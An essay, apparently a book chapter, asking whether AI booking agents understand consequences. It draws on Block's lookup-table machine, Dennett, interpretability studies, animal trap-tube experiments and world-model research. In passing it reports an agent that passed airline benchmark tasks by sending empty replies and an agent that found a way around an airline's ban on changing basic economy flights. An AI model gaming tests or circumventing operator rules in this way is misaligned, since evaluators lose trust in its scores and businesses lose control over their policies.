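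Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation that fits into an hour of typing and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. A smaller version stores a tree with one sensible reply to each thing the judge might type. Both versions satisfy the definition. Yet Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

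The same idea works for booking flights, though the table also needs entries for tool results and mailboxes, which are finite pieces of text just as customers' messages are. (Block extends his own machine to a robot with senses, arguing that one could divide any sensation into steps small enough to list.) The woman in Manchester wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon and hasn't mentioned her 15:10 flight to Madeira. One branch of the tree contains her request, the Madeira ticket in her mailbox and the two flights on sale, and continues with a booking on the earlier plane. A neighbouring branch has the Madeira flight at 19:00 and continues with a booking at the €96 fare. The machine passes this transfer test and every other one because somebody prepared for each of them. If she asks what would have happened on the later plane, it correctly replies that she would have missed her connection.

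By the working definition, which requires an agent to use its forecasts in choosing, the machine still doesn't understand consequences. It can produce the forecast, but the forecast plays no part in the choice. Suppose someone edits the entry about the later plane so that the machine forecasts a comfortable connection. The machine will still book the early plane, because that choice is in a different entry. An agent that had picked the early plane because of the forecast would now switch to the later, cheaper one. No conversation can reveal this difference while the table is complete and intact, so someone has to change something inside the machine to detect it.

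Block considers the objection that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the story of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn this stop thinking of him as a genius, so how a performance is produced can already matter to the everyday idea of intelligence. Block doesn't require a machine to think as humans do. He would accept as intelligent Martians whose minds work differently from ours, and his example excludes only processes as crude as looking things up.

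Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. One test for disagreements of this kind is whether they would persist if both sides knew every fact about the machine. This one would, since Block invented the machine and told his readers exactly how it works. He and Ben-Yami disagree about what "intelligent" means, so no record of an agent's bookings could settle their dispute.

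### How big the table would have to be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine, and Block himself estimates how large its table would be. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the programmers would have to list (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

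A booking dialogue is more modest. Suppose the machine can receive only 1,000 different messages at each turn, and the dialogue lasts 20 turns:

1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

A table with one entry for each of these dialogues, stored at one atom per entry, would need the atoms of roughly a thousand Suns. Even 1,000 messages is a low estimate, because a single search that returns ten flights, each at one of 500 possible prices, has 500¹⁰ possible results, or about 10²⁷.

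Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, responding to an early version of the argument at a conference in 1978, proposed changing the definition. Under his version, a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly and avoids explosive growth, in which each further step multiplies the resources it needs. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. If a system must avoid this growth altogether, humans may not qualify, since brains perhaps only delay it for long enough. If delaying it is sufficient, a table with clever space-saving tricks might qualify.

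Dennett's point has more force for actual machines than this exchange suggests. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he argued that nothing could pass a demanding Turing test without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. The test is a quick probe, like judging whether a city is great by whether a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and watch a professional match there on any given day. But a small town that had heard of the test could pass it by arranging exactly those attractions. Agent benchmarks have the same weakness. For example, the worked examples in the agent set-up turned out to contain tasks from the airline test.

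Today's language models are certainly not tables. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models memorise some of their training text word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in it. They add that a model may still succeed only on tasks close to its training examples. So the table's impossibility rules out only one of the alternatives to understanding.

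Whether an agent could pass by looking up answers in a table depends on the test. The airline in τ-bench serves 20 cities, so it has 20 × 19 = 380 one-way routes. With 365 days and three cabins, there are 416,100 possible requests for a one-way ticket. A phone could store an answer to each, such as "buy the cheapest", and these answers would suit every traveller whose other plans don't matter. The agent that passed airline tasks by sending empty replies is equivalent to a table with one entry.

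Other plans make the table grow quickly. Adding the departure time of an onward flight to the nearest quarter of an hour (96 values), whether there is a suitcase (2) and whether the flights are on one ticket (2) takes it to about 160 million entries. Ten more yes-or-no facts take it to about 164 billion. But a single rule covers every version of the suitcase problem: the landing time plus the time needed to collect the bag must come before the next airline's desk closes. A system with limited memory that has to handle many combinations of facts therefore does better with rules that follow how things work. A recent mathematical proof about general agents makes this idea precise. A test on a few simple trips doesn't create the same need for such rules. Experiments can show how varied a test has to be before shortcuts stop working.

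### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett argues that an organism or machine can do something well without first understanding it, which he calls competence without comprehension. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food. The chick needn't know why pushing helps, because natural selection has favoured chicks that push. A pocket calculator adds correctly without any idea of what a number is. Dennett thinks living things and machines usually work this way, and that human comprehension came late and is never complete.

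On his view, comprehension is made up of competences rather than being a separate ingredient that explains them, and a creature can have more or less of it. He distinguishes creatures with fixed responses from those that learn through reward, those that try out actions in an inner model before risking them, and those that also think with tools such as words and maps. A script that always selects, pays and confirms has only fixed responses. An agent trained with rewards for good bookings has learned which actions tend to be rewarded, though it need not foresee anything. If, before paying, it works out where the suitcase will be at 14:30, it is trying out the action in a model.

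Language models fit this ladder awkwardly because they have words from the start and may lack the inner model that came before words in animals. But the ladder suggests better questions than whether an agent understands, such as whether it notices the onward ticket, compares the times, holds back the payment, and can say what would have changed its choice. Each of these abilities adds to its comprehension in a way that another thousand routes in its table would not.

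Dennett's account is weak in one respect: it gives no rule for how many competences, or which ones, add up to understanding. Two people could agree on everything a booking agent can do and still disagree about whether it understands. And if understanding is nothing but competences, a complete table seems to have it too. Dennett can answer that no such table will ever exist. Block could accept that and still insist on his point about the concept, so they have little left to argue about for any agent that could be built.

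### From ordinary observation to a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue for a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what any user can observe. When someone asks ChatGPT to plan a weekend in Paris, it suggests what to do and in what order, and Cappelen and Dever infer that it understood the request.

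Cappelen and Dever derive the rest by ordinary inferences, treating each step as a reasonable default that contrary evidence could overturn. Anything that understands English questions knows what the words mean. If it reliably answers questions on a topic, it knows things about that topic and believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and anything that has intentions has goals.

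They say that Block's machine doesn't refute this argument, because they claim only that talking sensibly is strong evidence of having a mind, not that it is the same as having one. A witness who finds a man standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand may conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. This seems right about the table. By Bayes' rule, a rival explanation matters in proportion to how probable it was beforehand, and nobody thinks a company has secretly stored 10⁶⁰ dialogues.

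Shortcuts are a different matter because agents do use them, as the near misses at the airline desk showed. Cappelen and Dever accept that someone can answer correctly by memorising the answers in advance, and that we should infer reasoning only when there is no evidence against it. With booking agents, there is sometimes evidence that the agent used a shortcut instead.

Cappelen and Dever also rely on people's skill at detecting minds, which they put at well over 99% accuracy. Hardly anyone believes a refrigerator thinks, and even ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, didn't fool people for long. But when people built up this record, nearly everything that could hold a conversation was human, so they may have been detecting humans, and detecting minds only because humans have them. Cappelen and Dever reply that readers happily attribute minds to fictional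 creatures with very strange bodies. But people who can look past an odd body may still be misled by fluent language, and in fiction the author decides who has a mind.

Their argument about failures is more persuasive. Children make things up and adults misremember, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Likewise, the agent that quoted the wrong price for an upgrade may well have had a false belief about the fare. But a traveller needs to know whether the agent has the right belief about this particular payment and acts on it.

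### Six abilities

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills gives a more exact account of what it takes to understand why something is so. Believing the correct explanation is not enough, she argues in *Understanding Why* (2016), because a person could pick that up from a friend and be unable to do anything with it. Someone who understands has the link between the reason and the result under their control. Hills spells this out as six abilities, which are easy to try on the missed flight to Madeira:

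| Ability | What the booking agent should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | Notice that something is missing if the traveller's account leaves out the suitcase |
| Explain it in one's own words | Tell her why the 14:20 landing is too late, without copying the airline's rules |
| Draw the result from the reason | Conclude from the landing time and the suitcase deadline that she will miss the plane |
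| Do the same in a similar case | Conclude that a passenger whose train arrives at 17:50 will miss a ferry that shuts its gates at 17:45 |
| Give the reason for the result | When told that she missed the plane, identify the suitcase deadline |
| Do the same in a similar case | When told that the passenger missed the ferry, identify the time the gates shut |

This is a much better test than a finished booking, because two of the six abilities concern new cases and so test transfer. A leading language model would probably manage all six in conversation today. But an agent can have an ability without using it, so it could pass Hills's test and still buy the €96 ticket. The TravelPlanner agents, for example, noted the need to save money and then ignored it.

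So Hills's list mainly covers the first half of the working definition, telling what would follow, while the second half needs evidence from actual choices. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also examine a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act separately. Whether Hills's abilities constitute understanding or are only its usual signs is a dispute about the word, but it is fairly easy to gather evidence on whether a particular agent has them.

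### Opening the machine

If the trouble with Block's machine lies in its inner workings, it makes sense to examine those of real models. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review research that traces the computations in trained networks. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels of it. At the lowest, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, contained a pattern of activity that appeared whenever it processed pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge or text about it in any of several languages. At the next level, a model keeps track of facts and how they change. At the highest, it replaces a collection of facts with the principle behind them.

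Neel Nanda and colleagues observed a small network making that last step. They trained it on sums that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The full table of such sums has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. The network first memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. The researchers disabled parts of the network and found that it now represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation. Meanwhile, a training rule that penalised large connection strengths had removed the memorised answers. The network had started as something like Block's machine and ended with a method, but its answers to the sums it had memorised were the same before and after.

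Another experiment used the board game Othello, in which one move can flip many discs from black to white or back. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games from a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had left out of its training. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they flipped a black disc in that internal record but not in the real game, the model made moves that were legal only on the altered board.

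Changing the Othello model's record of the board changes its move, whereas the prankster's edit to the forecast in Block's machine leaves the choice as it was. The equivalent test for the Lisbon booking would be to find where the agent's language model represents the time of the Madeira flight, shift it from 15:10 to 19:00, and see whether the agent now buys the €96 ticket. If it did, that would be about the most direct evidence possible that the agent used the connection in choosing. The test would also be much harder to do, because travel is far more complicated than Othello, which, as Beckmann and Queloz caution, has 64 squares, three possible states for each and no hidden information.

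Their most important finding for booking agents is that good and shallow mechanisms coexist in the same model. In tests with logical arguments, researchers located a circuit that handled the logic correctly, but other mechanisms overrode it when the premises sounded absurd. In the same way, an agent might compare two flight times correctly and still buy the cheap ticket because the word "cheapest" has more influence on its choice. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one can't tell from even broad success whether a few principles or many shortcuts produced it. That goes a little too far, because the adding network's change of method was plain from outside as soon as anyone tried it on sums it had not seen.

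Cappelen and Dever doubt that looking inside a model can settle what it thinks. They argue that when researchers find a unit that responds to dogs' snouts, the researchers supply the label "snout" themselves, and nothing in the network makes it correct. They add that part of following a rule can happen outside the thinker, as when other people correct a speaker's grammar. This second point fits booking agents well. The lodging checker in *AutoRefine* was separate from the language model, so anyone inspecting only the model would have missed it.

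The point about labels is less damaging, at least to the Othello result. Altering the internal record changes the moves in the way one would predict if the record stood for the board. People can dispute whether the word "about" truly applies to the record without disputing that it controls the moves.

### Predicting a missed flight and knowing what a rule is for

Suppose an inspection found that the booking agent made its choices using an accurate world model that tracked planes, money and suitcases. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that this could still fall short of human understanding. They are responding to AI researchers, such as Yann LeCun, who link understanding to world models. They don't deny that machines can understand. They decline to define "understanding" and argue from cases in the philosophy of science.

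Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling, laid out in branching chains that test whether a number is prime. Someone lines up 641 dominoes as the input and tips the first one. A domino on the path that signals a divisor never falls. With a model that tracks every domino, we could say that its neighbours never fell either, and trace this back as far as we like. The illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that appears nowhere in the list of standing and fallen dominoes.

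Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. A reader can check every line of a mathematical proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. A student can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

One could reply that a good world model would include "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders could respond to any failure by adding a richer state. That is a fair objection to a general theory of understanding, but it matters less for a particular system, because one can test whether that system has a particular abstract idea. For instance, one could rebuild the domino computer with a completely different layout and ask the system which path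 will fall for 641. A system that has grasped what the machine is for can answer at once, while one that only tracks dominoes has to simulate the new layout from the start.

For the trip to Madeira, tracking is enough. An agent that foresees the late suitcase and therefore books the early plane meets the working definition, even if it has no idea why airlines close their desks when they do. Someone who reserves "understanding" for a grasp of deeper reasons will object, but only to the use of the word. *Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* suggests asking when it is reasonable for people to credit a model with understanding, instead of whether the understanding is "real". The traveller may reasonably credit the agent with understanding if that helps her predict what it will do with her card.

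Whether an agent knows what a rule is for can affect what it does. An agent could find Claude Opus 4.5's way around the ban on changing basic economy flights just by tracking what each step makes possible. To see why the airline might object, it would have to know the rule's purpose, which is presumably to charge more to people who want the freedom to change their plans. Suppose the airline has oversold a flight, and a passenger with a basic economy ticket offers to take a later one. The rule forbids the change, though the airline would welcome it. An agent that knows the rule's purpose should pass the offer on to a human colleague, while one that knows only which changes the rules allow will turn her down.

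## The trap tube: how animal researchers separate success from causal understanding

Monkeys can't explain what a rule is for, so researchers have had to judge what monkeys understand from their behavior. Since the 1990s, many have used the trap tube, a puzzle that an animal can solve either by foreseeing where a piece of food will go or by following a simple habit. Their arguments about the puzzle apply directly to booking agents.

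### One tube, two explanations

The tube is made of clear plastic, lies horizontally and is open at both ends. Halfway along, a hole in the floor leads down into a closed box, the trap. The experimenter places food on one side of the hole, and the animal has a stick that fits snugly into the tube. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning From Others' Mistakes?*, used a tube 60 cm long. Suppose the food lies 20 cm from the left end. If the animal inserts the stick at the left, it pushes the food into the trap, but if it inserts the stick at the right, the stick passes over the hole and pushes the food out at the left. The experimenter varies which side the food is on from trial to trial, so an animal that guesses, or always uses the same end, gets the food about half the time.

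An animal that nearly always gets the food may understand that food falls into holes, or it may have learned to insert the stick into the end farther from the food. This rule always works when the trap is exactly in the middle, and an animal can follow it without looking at the hole.

*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports 140 trap-tube trials with each of four capuchins that could already push food out of a tube without a trap. Three of them never did better than chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of the last 60 trials. On a benchmark that records only outcomes, Rb would appear to have mastered the task.

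The researchers then moved the trap away from the middle. Suppose the trap is 15 cm from the left end and the food is at 20 cm. The food is still nearer the left end, so an animal using the distance rule inserts the stick at the right and pushes the food into the trap. Rb got the food on only 20% of these trials. A monkey that was merely confused by the new tube would have scored about 50%, so the low score is good evidence that Rb was using the distance rule.

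Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, repeated the experiment with five chimpanzees, two of which learned the original task. With the trap off centre, one of them made a mistake only on its first attempt, while the other made three mistakes in 30 trials. The researchers concluded that the chimpanzees weren't using the distance rule and probably understood the cause. But a chimpanzee could have started with the distance rule and quickly replaced it when it stopped working. First attempts are especially informative because the animal hasn't yet had a chance to learn from the new tube.

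### Megan and the upside-down trap

The psychologist Daniel Povinelli reported a different transfer test in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). One of his four chimpanzees, Megan, learned to avoid the trap. He and James Reaux then turned the tube over, so the trap was above the food and couldn't catch anything. Megan still inserted the stick into the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. They concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked. More broadly, Povinelli thinks chimpanzees notice which events go together and act on these patterns, but don't reason about things they can't observe, such as gravity.

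This test is flawed because Megan lost nothing by taking her precaution. With the trap upside down, the food came out whichever end she used, so even an animal that understood the trap perfectly would have had no reason to change its habit.

Francisco Silva, Dana Page and Kathleen Silva showed in 2005 that adult humans behave much as Megan did. They asked ten students to push chocolates out of tubes with working traps, upside-down traps or no traps. The students avoided the working traps whenever they could. When the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the far end on 36 of 40 trials with upside-down traps and on 16 of 20 trials with no trap. But when the chocolate was in the middle of a tube with upside-down traps, they pushed from each end equally often. So they were probably choosing the shortest push, and Megan may have been too, because her food was always nearer one end.

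The same researchers showed 19 students drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a reward. One side of the table had a hole, but not in the reward's path. Depending on the drawing, 15 or 16 students chose the side without a hole, and most explained that the reward was safer there. They avoided the harmless hole because they knew that a reward can fall into a hole.

Megan's result was very weak evidence about whether she understood traps. Suppose an animal that understands traps uses the far end 90% of the time when the trap is upside down, as the students did, and an animal with only the distance rule uses it every time. Seeing that choice once has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers an undecided observer's belief that the animal understands traps from 50% to about 47%. Megan made the choice 39 times, but all 39 could have come from one preference, so the repetitions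 add little.

Rb's failures with the off-centre trap are far more informative because they cost food. Suppose a creature that understands traps fails 5% of these trials and one with the distance rule fails 80%. A single failure then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, and the undecided observer drops to 6%. (The 80% is Rb's own failure rate, but the 5% is a guess.)

Passing the upside-down test is ambiguous too. *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes* (Martin-Ordas and Call, 2009) points out that turning the tube over changes its appearance as well as its function. An animal that stops avoiding the trap may have noticed that it no longer works, or may just see an unfamiliar object.

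### Tubes in which the habit costs food

Later researchers built tubes in which an animal loses food by following the wrong rule. Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton, in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), put two traps in the floor of one tube. Only one of them caught the food, so a rook had to choose between them on every trial. In one version, the harmless trap had a cover and the food slid over it. In another, it had no bottom, so the food fell through and the bird could pick it up.

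Seven of the eight rooks solved the first tube, and all seven then solved the second. But the working trap looked the same in both, so the rooks might have learned to move food away from anything that looked like it. The final two tubes made this rule useless by combining the two harmless traps. In one, stoppers closed the ends of the tube, so the food could only come out through the bottomless trap. In the other, the tube sat so low that food in the bottomless trap had nowhere to fall, and the rook had to slide it over the covered trap instead.

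Only one of the seven rooks passed both final tests. Luck is unlikely to explain its success, because if a guessing rook has a one-in-twenty chance of passing each test, the chance that at least one of seven passes both is less than 2%. But the result doesn't show that rooks in general understand traps. *Non tool-using rooks, Corvus frugilegus, solve the trap-tube problem*, by Tebbich, Seed and colleagues, reports that three of seven rooks solved a modified tube and none passed the transfer tests.

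New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools in the wild, did better in some ways. *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments that Taylor and his colleagues published in 2009. Three of six crows learned to pull food out of a tube without losing it in the trap. They still succeeded after the researchers removed irrelevant cues, such as a blue rim around the hole. When the researchers turned the tube over, the crows stopped avoiding the trap.

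The same three crows then solved a task that looked quite different, in which they had to choose between two pieces of food on a table, one behind a hole. To check whether crows simply dislike holes, the researchers gave the table task to eight crows that had never learned the tube task, and none did better than chance. So the successful crows had apparently carried over something from the tube.

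According to Taylor, the crows' success didn't come from understanding gravity. They failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap food. They knew to keep food away from a hole, but not that food gets stuck in a hole with a base and falls through one without. On Woodward's account of causes, they could answer some what-if questions about traps but not others. Similarly, a booking agent might know that short connections are risky without knowing that the risk depends on the suitcase.

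### Watching a cup cross a hole

One clever experiment, by Martin-Ordas and Call, removes the tool. They hid food under one of two upside-down cups without letting the ape see which. The cups stood on a platform with two holes, one covered with clear plastic. The experimenter dragged one cup across the covered hole and the other across the open one. Nothing fell, so the food had to be under the cup that had crossed the covered hole.

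On the first trial, 22 of 31 apes chose the right cup. When opaque covers hid both holes, only 11 did. In another version, the experimenters dragged both cups across covered holes and only afterwards opened the hole beside the empty cup. The final scene was the same as in the main experiment, but the open hole no longer indicated where the food was. The apes chose no better than chance. An ape that just avoided cups near holes would have done equally well in both versions, so the successful apes must have used what happened while the cups were moving.

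A booking test could use the same idea by giving an agent two histories that end on the same screen. In one, a payment tool hangs after taking the money, and in the other it hangs before taking it. If the agent can look up its bank balance, it should retry the payment only in the second case.

The apes' understanding still seems patchy. Those that did well with the cups tended to do well at a trap table, but their cup scores barely correlated with their scores on the tube. The cup test also gives a probability only for the group, and nine of the 31 apes got the first trial wrong. These results don't show that every ape made the inference, or that an ape that made it would use it everywhere.

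### What a failed test leaves open

An animal can also fail because the task is awkward. In earlier trap-table experiments, the rakes were already in place and the animal had to choose which one to pull. Fewer than 10% of chimpanzees learned to choose correctly within 20 trials. In *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, Girndt, Meier and Call let apes decide where to put the tool themselves, and 74% succeeded within ten trials, even though the hole was just as much of a hazard.

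Using a tool may also take up attention that the animal needs for the trap. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, Völter and Call (2014) found that apes moving a reward through a maze with their fingers did better than apes using a tool, and partly planned several moves ahead. The tool users didn't learn to avoid the traps. Völter and Call suggest that keeping track of both the tool and the surface overloads them. An agent may likewise know that a suitcase makes a connection tighter, but forget this while struggling with an unfamiliar payment form.

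Young children fail the trap tube too. In Horner and Whiten's experiment, three- and four-year-olds who had watched an adult retrieve the reward succeeded about half the time, no better than chance. The typical five- or six-year-old succeeded on nine of ten trials. Children can solve simpler problems involving gravity by the age of three, so the younger children's failure on the tube does not show that they had no idea that things fall.

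Horner and Whiten also watched how two of their chimpanzees came to succeed, which took at least 80 trials. The animals often began at the wrong end and, if the food came close to the trap, sometimes pulled out the stick and started from the other side. They made five or six small pushes per trial, even when the food was moving safely away from the trap. Both also held a hand under the solid plastic as if to catch the food. Horner and Whiten call this an anticipatory strategy, because the animal watches the result of each push before deciding on the next. An animal with a representational strategy works out the right end in advance.

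Watching each step is sensible with a tube, because a chimpanzee can take back a small push, but it works poorly for actions that can't be undone, such as buying a non-refundable ticket.

Some researchers doubt that better transfer tests can ever settle whether an animal reasons about causes. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that the new task has to be similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that appearances alone won't help. Nobody has a principled way to decide how similar the tasks should be. Povinelli thinks animals' representations of what they perceive can explain all the results so far.

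This is a strong objection to saying that a crow has a concept of gravity. It is weaker against a claim about consequences in the working sense used here, since an animal may foresee that food will drop without knowing why. A transfer test can also still serve the more modest purpose of ruling out a particular shortcut. The off-centre tube can show whether Rb used the distance rule, even if it can't rule out every other rule a monkey might learn. Ruling out other rules is harder with language models, because they are trained on so much text that a tester can rarely be sure a task is new to them.

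### A booking test with a useless precaution

These experiments suggest how to test AI agents. A test should compare explanations that predict different behaviour, and the agent should lose something if it chooses wrongly. People should take the same test, as they already do in research on AI systems playing unfamiliar games. One failure shouldn't count as proof that the agent understands nothing.

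A booking test could follow these rules by making a usual precaution useless in one case and harmful in another. The test below and its travel rules are invented for illustration.

A man asks an agent to book a trip with one change of planes. The agent finds two itineraries at the same price, one with 90 minutes between the flights and the other with six hours. Choosing the longer gap is the usual precaution. The test varies two facts, both of which the agent can look up:

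- **The suitcase.** On some tickets the airline transfers it to the second plane. On others the man has to collect it and check it in again, which takes two and a half hours.
- **The passport.** The country where he changes planes lets holders of some passports wait for no more than four hours. If his wait would be longer, the airline won't let him board the first flight.

| | No limit on his wait | Four-hour limit |
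|---|---|---|
| He must collect his suitcase | Book the six-hour gap | Book neither and explain why |
| The airline transfers his suitcase | Either works | Book the 90-minute gap |

When there is no limit and the airline transfers the suitcase, the six-hour gap is like Megan's precaution with the upside-down trap. It only adds some protection against delays, but a sensible person might still choose it, so this case shouldn't affect the score. When there is a four-hour limit and the airline transfers the suitcase, the six-hour gap strands him in Manchester.

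An agent that always books the longer gap gets only one of the three scored cases right, and so does an agent that never books anything. An agent that looks only at the suitcase, booking the long gap if he must collect it and the short gap otherwise, gets two right. So does an agent that looks only at the passport and books the short gap whenever there is a limit. An agent that guesses at random among the two itineraries and no booking has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right.

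An agent could still pass by memorising the table, so the next round raises the limit from four hours to eight and changes nothing else. The six-hour gap is now allowed for everyone. An agent that works out what will happen should book it for the man who has to collect his suitcase, while one that has memorised "limit and suitcase, so refuse" will still turn him away. A later round could replace the planes with a train and a ferry, much as Taylor and his colleagues replaced the trap tube with a trap table.

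Human participants should take the test with the same documents and booking tools, and earn money for each trip that works. If half of them also strand the man with the four-hour limit, an agent's failure there is only weak evidence that it lacks foresight, because the rule may be too hard to find or the wording may be unclear.

If people do well and the agent fails, the testers can add the passport rule to the man's request and rerun the case. An agent that now books the right flight could already work out the consequence but hadn't looked up the rule. More information won't help an agent that quotes the four-hour limit and still books the six-hour gap.

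## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the underlying rules

Researchers can train a small model from scratch on a single kind of data, so they know everything it has seen, the exact rules that produced the data, and whether a test is new to the model. In 2024 and 2025, Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his colleagues trained models this way on taxi routes and planetary orbits. Both models predicted very accurately but seemed not to have learned the street map or the law of gravity behind the data. Other researchers have since examined or retrained similar models, and their results overturn part of that conclusion.

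### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, began with the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They described the borough as a network of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route in their data consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north, north-east, east". Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned to predict the next item in the list. Their training data included neither a map nor the intersections along the way.

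The ride records don't include the routes either, so the researchers made them up. They did this in three ways and trained a separate model on each set:

- Shortest paths: the shortest route between the pickup and the drop-off (2.9 million routes).
- Noisy shortest paths: the shortest route after adding imaginary traffic delays (31 million routes).
- Random walks: a route that starts at a random intersection and turns at random (91 million routes).

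All three models did well on trips that weren't in their training data. Between 96% and 99% of their routes followed real streets all the way to the destination, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

Then the researchers added detours, a transfer test like the off-centre trap. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. They always kept the destination reachable.

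| Training routes | Legal next turns | Valid routes without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | nearly 100% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes average about 39 turns, so when 1% of turns are detours, roughly a third of trips include at least one. About the same share of the shortest-path model's trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a trip. The random-walk model handled detours far better, but when 75% of turns were detours, its success rate fell to 51% if each detour was the legal turn the model had ranked lowest.

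The researchers also drew the street map implied by each model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program drew every real street that a route followed. Where a route took an impossible turn, the program added an invented street, up to half a mile long, chosen to make as much of the remaining route as possible fit the map. All three maps were tangled, with streets labelled north-west that head east and flyovers crossing other streets. Even with invented streets, the program couldn't fit 24% of the shortest-path model's routes onto its map, 35% of the noisy model's and 31% of the random-walk model's.

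A model with a perfect map might still make occasional random errors, so the researchers took correct routes and randomly changed turns at the random-walk model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the map from the model's routes did. The model's errors therefore weren't just random, though this comparison doesn't show what kind of errors they were.

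### Why legal moves prove so little

Vafa and colleagues use a stacking game to explain how a model can score almost perfectly on next moves and know nothing. The board has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 disks, and players drop disks until it is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Imagine a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, which makes 1,001 possible heights, so the share of positions without a full column is

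(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

Every choice is legal in all of those positions, so the program makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Booking is similar, since an agent can search for flights at almost any point without causing an error.

The remedy is to look further ahead. Suppose column 3 has room for three more disks in one position and ten more in another, while the other columns are nearly empty. Any single move is legal in both positions, but dropping four more disks into column 3 is legal only in the one with more room. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal in only one of them.

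Two economy tickets at the simulated airline desk, one with insurance and one without, also look alike at first, because the customer can cancel either on the day of booking. The insurance matters only if she falls ill the following week, so an agent that confuses the tickets may make no visible mistake for days.

Vafa and colleagues derived two measures from this idea. The compression measure tests whether a model treats two routes to the same place alike. The researchers take two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, then sample 30 continuations of one. The model passes if it gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route as well. The distinction measure tests whether the model can tell two places apart. The researchers find short sequences of turns that are possible from one place but not the other, and check whether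 the model accepts them only where they are possible.

| Training routes | Location read correctly from inside the model | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, the random-walk model treated the same place the same way every time. Its 50% score comes entirely from longer continuations.

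The 1% cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and changing it affects the scores. With a cut-off of 0.01%, the random-walk model looked much more like a street map, scoring 79% for treating the same place alike and 97% for telling places apart. The shortest-path model still scored only 36% and 29%.

Vafa and colleagues gave similar tests to general language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined all the seats. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same arrangements and asked whether further statements could be true. It treated the two sets alike in only 21% of cases.

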